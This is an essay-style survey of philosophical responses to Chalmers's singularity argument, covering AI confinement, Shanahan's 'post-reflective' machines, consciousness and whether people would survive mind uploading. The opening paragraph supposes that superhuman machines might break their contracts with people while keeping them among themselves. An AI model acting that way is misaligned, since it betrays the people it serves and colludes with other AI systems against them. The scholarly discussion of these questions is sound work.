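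Hanson's best answer is that the machines would need contracts with one another, and breaking their contracts with people might destroy trust in all the others. But parties to contracts can distinguish between insiders and outsiders. Chalmers mentions what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. In North America, settlers broke many treaties with native nations while still enforcing contracts among themselves, and their commerce did not collapse.

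Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI and thought people should never release it, whereas Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined AI+ eventually and wanted the first one to be benign. The writer Pamela McCorduck held, in Awret's summary, that human values are too varied for designers to build them into a machine in any simple way. The mathematician Burton Voorhees considered how superhuman machines might differ from us in their senses as well as their thinking. The philosopher Eric Steinhart traced connections with theology, and the writer Damien Broderick traced connections with science fiction. Chalmers noticed that very few of the stories Broderick discussed involve machines designing better machines. The closest was John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which people under attack by aliens build machines that design ever more intelligent machines until they can win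 the war.

### What a superhuman mind would think of philosophy

In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) asks what it would mean for a mind to be better than ours in kind, and not just faster, larger or more numerous. He looks for the answer in a limitation he thinks all human minds share. People can distinguish how things seem from how they are, and anyone who can do that can also wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they experience is an illusion. Descartes concluded that he could at least be certain of his own existence as a thinker. Shanahan believes this picture of a self cut off from the world produces the mind–body problem and other puzzles that philosophers never settle.

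Shanahan calls people who have had Descartes's thought "reflective", and imagines a "post-reflective" mind that has worked through such puzzles and no longer finds them compelling. He sees hints of this state in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Zen Buddhism, where *satori* means awakening. Few if any people reach it, because evolution gave them a strong sense of self that helped them survive. A machine might reach it more easily. Shanahan imagines a society of AIs that regularly split in two and merge with one another. They would have little use for the idea of a single self that lasts through time, and might say only "there is thought" instead of "I think".

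Such a machine might have no wish to reproduce or to improve itself. If every AI+ were like this, Shanahan writes, there would be AI+ but no AI++, and satori would be a motivational defeater. He does not predict this, since a machine could reach AI++ before it became post-reflective, and some powerful AIs might never get past the earlier stages. A machine stuck at an earlier stage would not be AI+ by his definition, but it could be by Chalmers's, and it might keep building successors even if post-reflective machines did not. As a defeater, satori therefore has the same weakness as other forms of reluctance.

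Chalmers was amused that Shanahan's superhuman minds held the philosophical views Shanahan already liked. By the same reasoning, he joked, AI++ systems would certainly be dualists like himself. He thought they would more likely have insights nobody had anticipated, and that these insights might be the best hope of solving the problem of consciousness.

### Why the self came into it

Consciousness and personal identity came up because Chalmers asks, in the last part of his 2010 paper, what would become of people in a world with AI++. They might die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers preferred the last. He argues, in text he later reprinted as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), that people would probably have to give up their biological brains altogether to match the machines' speed and capacity. They could do this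 by uploading, which means moving their mental processes from the brain to a computer. Anyone considering it would want to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Neither answer affects the four-line argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Even if uploading killed the person and left a machine that experienced nothing, researchers could improve that machine into AI+. People who thought uploading was fatal would be less willing to try it, but engineers could still build AI+ in other ways.

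### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown on consciousness

Chalmers believes an upload could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so at every stage they say they feel normal. If consciousness vanished during the process, it would vanish either suddenly, when a single neuron was replaced, or gradually, so that people with half-faded experience would sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

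Chalmers also believes that consciousness is a "further fact", meaning that someone could know everything about a system's physical structure and still be unable to work out what, if anything, it experiences. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, reads the singularity paper as a kind of mystery story, "a cunningly devised intellectual trap". Chalmers took him to mean that its real subject was consciousness. Dennett thought the replacement argument should have led Chalmers to give up his belief in a further fact, and suggested seven psychological reasons why he might cling to it, among them faith and fame.

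Chalmers replied that the replacement argument shows only that if either a brain or an equivalent circuit is conscious, so is the other. If the physical facts about neurons don't settle what a person experiences, the physical facts about circuits don't either. This is a good answer, since an argument that two things are alike can't show what either is like. He dismissed the psychological explanations because many people without his history or reputation share his view. The two later discussed machines themselves in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where Chalmers said that all the human minds that have ever existed occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

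The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared the view. He held that there is a gap between physical processes and consciousness, so it takes a "leap of faith" to attribute consciousness to anyone else. He still thought that machines that seem conscious will almost certainly be conscious, and Chalmers largely agreed with him. Kurzweil and Dennett also show how little these questions have to do with the four lines. Kurzweil was one of the singularity's strongest supporters, while Dennett, who thinks there is nothing to consciousness beyond what a system does, was sceptical about it.

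Brown used simulated worlds to defend the view that consciousness is biological. Opponents of materialism often argue from the possibility of zombies, which are physical duplicates of people that lack consciousness. Brown thought a materialist could accept that zombies are possible. If consciousness is biological, a simulated person is not conscious. But in a perfect simulation of our physics, he argued, that person would be a physical duplicate of a real one, and so a zombie. Chalmers denied that the simulated person would be a physical duplicate, because a simulated brain does what a brain does but is made of silicon instead of neurons.

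### Whether anyone would survive uploading

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original, and Chalmers gives an argument for each side. Suppose engineers copy a man called Dave into a computer without harming him. It is natural to say that the man is still Dave and that the computer holds a copy. If so, it is hard to see how killing the man could turn the copy into Dave. Now suppose they instead replace 1% of his brain each month for a hundred months. No single month's replacement seems enough to kill him, so he apparently survives the whole process. If he would survive it over a hundred months, he should also survive it over hours or seconds, and it is hard to see why doing it all at once would be different.

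The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about instant uploading, so at least one of them is wrong. Chalmers leaned towards the view that a person would survive it, but he would hesitate to have his own brain destroyed on that basis. He was fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. Other philosophers are divided about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive this, and 31% thought it would be death.

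The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone would survive uploading. They argued that someone uploaded from Australia to a computer in America would get there without passing through the points in between, and that objects do not move like that. Schneider was blunter in Nautilus: "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you."

Chalmers answered that some objects do move like that. A university can move to another town the moment its governors issue a decree, as he imagines Yale doing in the eighteenth century. The example disproves the general rule, but it may not show much about people, because whether a university is still the same one may be a question about words, and survival seems to be more than that. Chalmers gives the same reason in his own paper when he warns against drawing lessons from a ship whose planks are all replaced.

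Corabi and Schneider thought that gradual uploading had the same defect, because there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into being. Chalmers has the better argument here. The process he describes has no such moment, because each circuit joins a working brain, which goes from wholly biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and so on. Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, engineers could send the same stream to two places. Chalmers doubted that two separate replacements could both be working parts of one brain. He thought that if they could, the case would be like splitting a brain in half while its owner was awake, which is just as puzzling when no computers are involved.

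The philosopher Barry Dainton holds that a person survives as long as their stream of consciousness continues. Dreamless sleep interrupts the stream, so he adds that experiences before and after sleep belong to the same person if they would have formed one stream had the person stayed conscious in between. On his view, people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. He thought Chalmers was inconsistent in treating continuity as the best guide to survival while suspecting that survival might be a further fact. Chalmers replied that the best guide can still be fallible, since he could imagine one self replacing another partway through an unbroken stream without anyone noticing.

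The psychologist Susan Blackmore denied that there was anything to lose. In *She won't be me*, she accepted that nobody survives even from one moment to the next. Chalmers had presented this as a pessimistic thought, but she found it "rather liberating and thrilling". She thought that her present self would soon be gone, though its actions would still affect the many selves that came after it. Chalmers agreed that if there are no deep facts about survival, there may be no good reason for people to care about their own futures in the special way they do. But he found that he could not stop caring, and he supposed that most people couldn't either. He thought that if they came to care about their uploaded selves as much as they now care about who they will be tomorrow, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.
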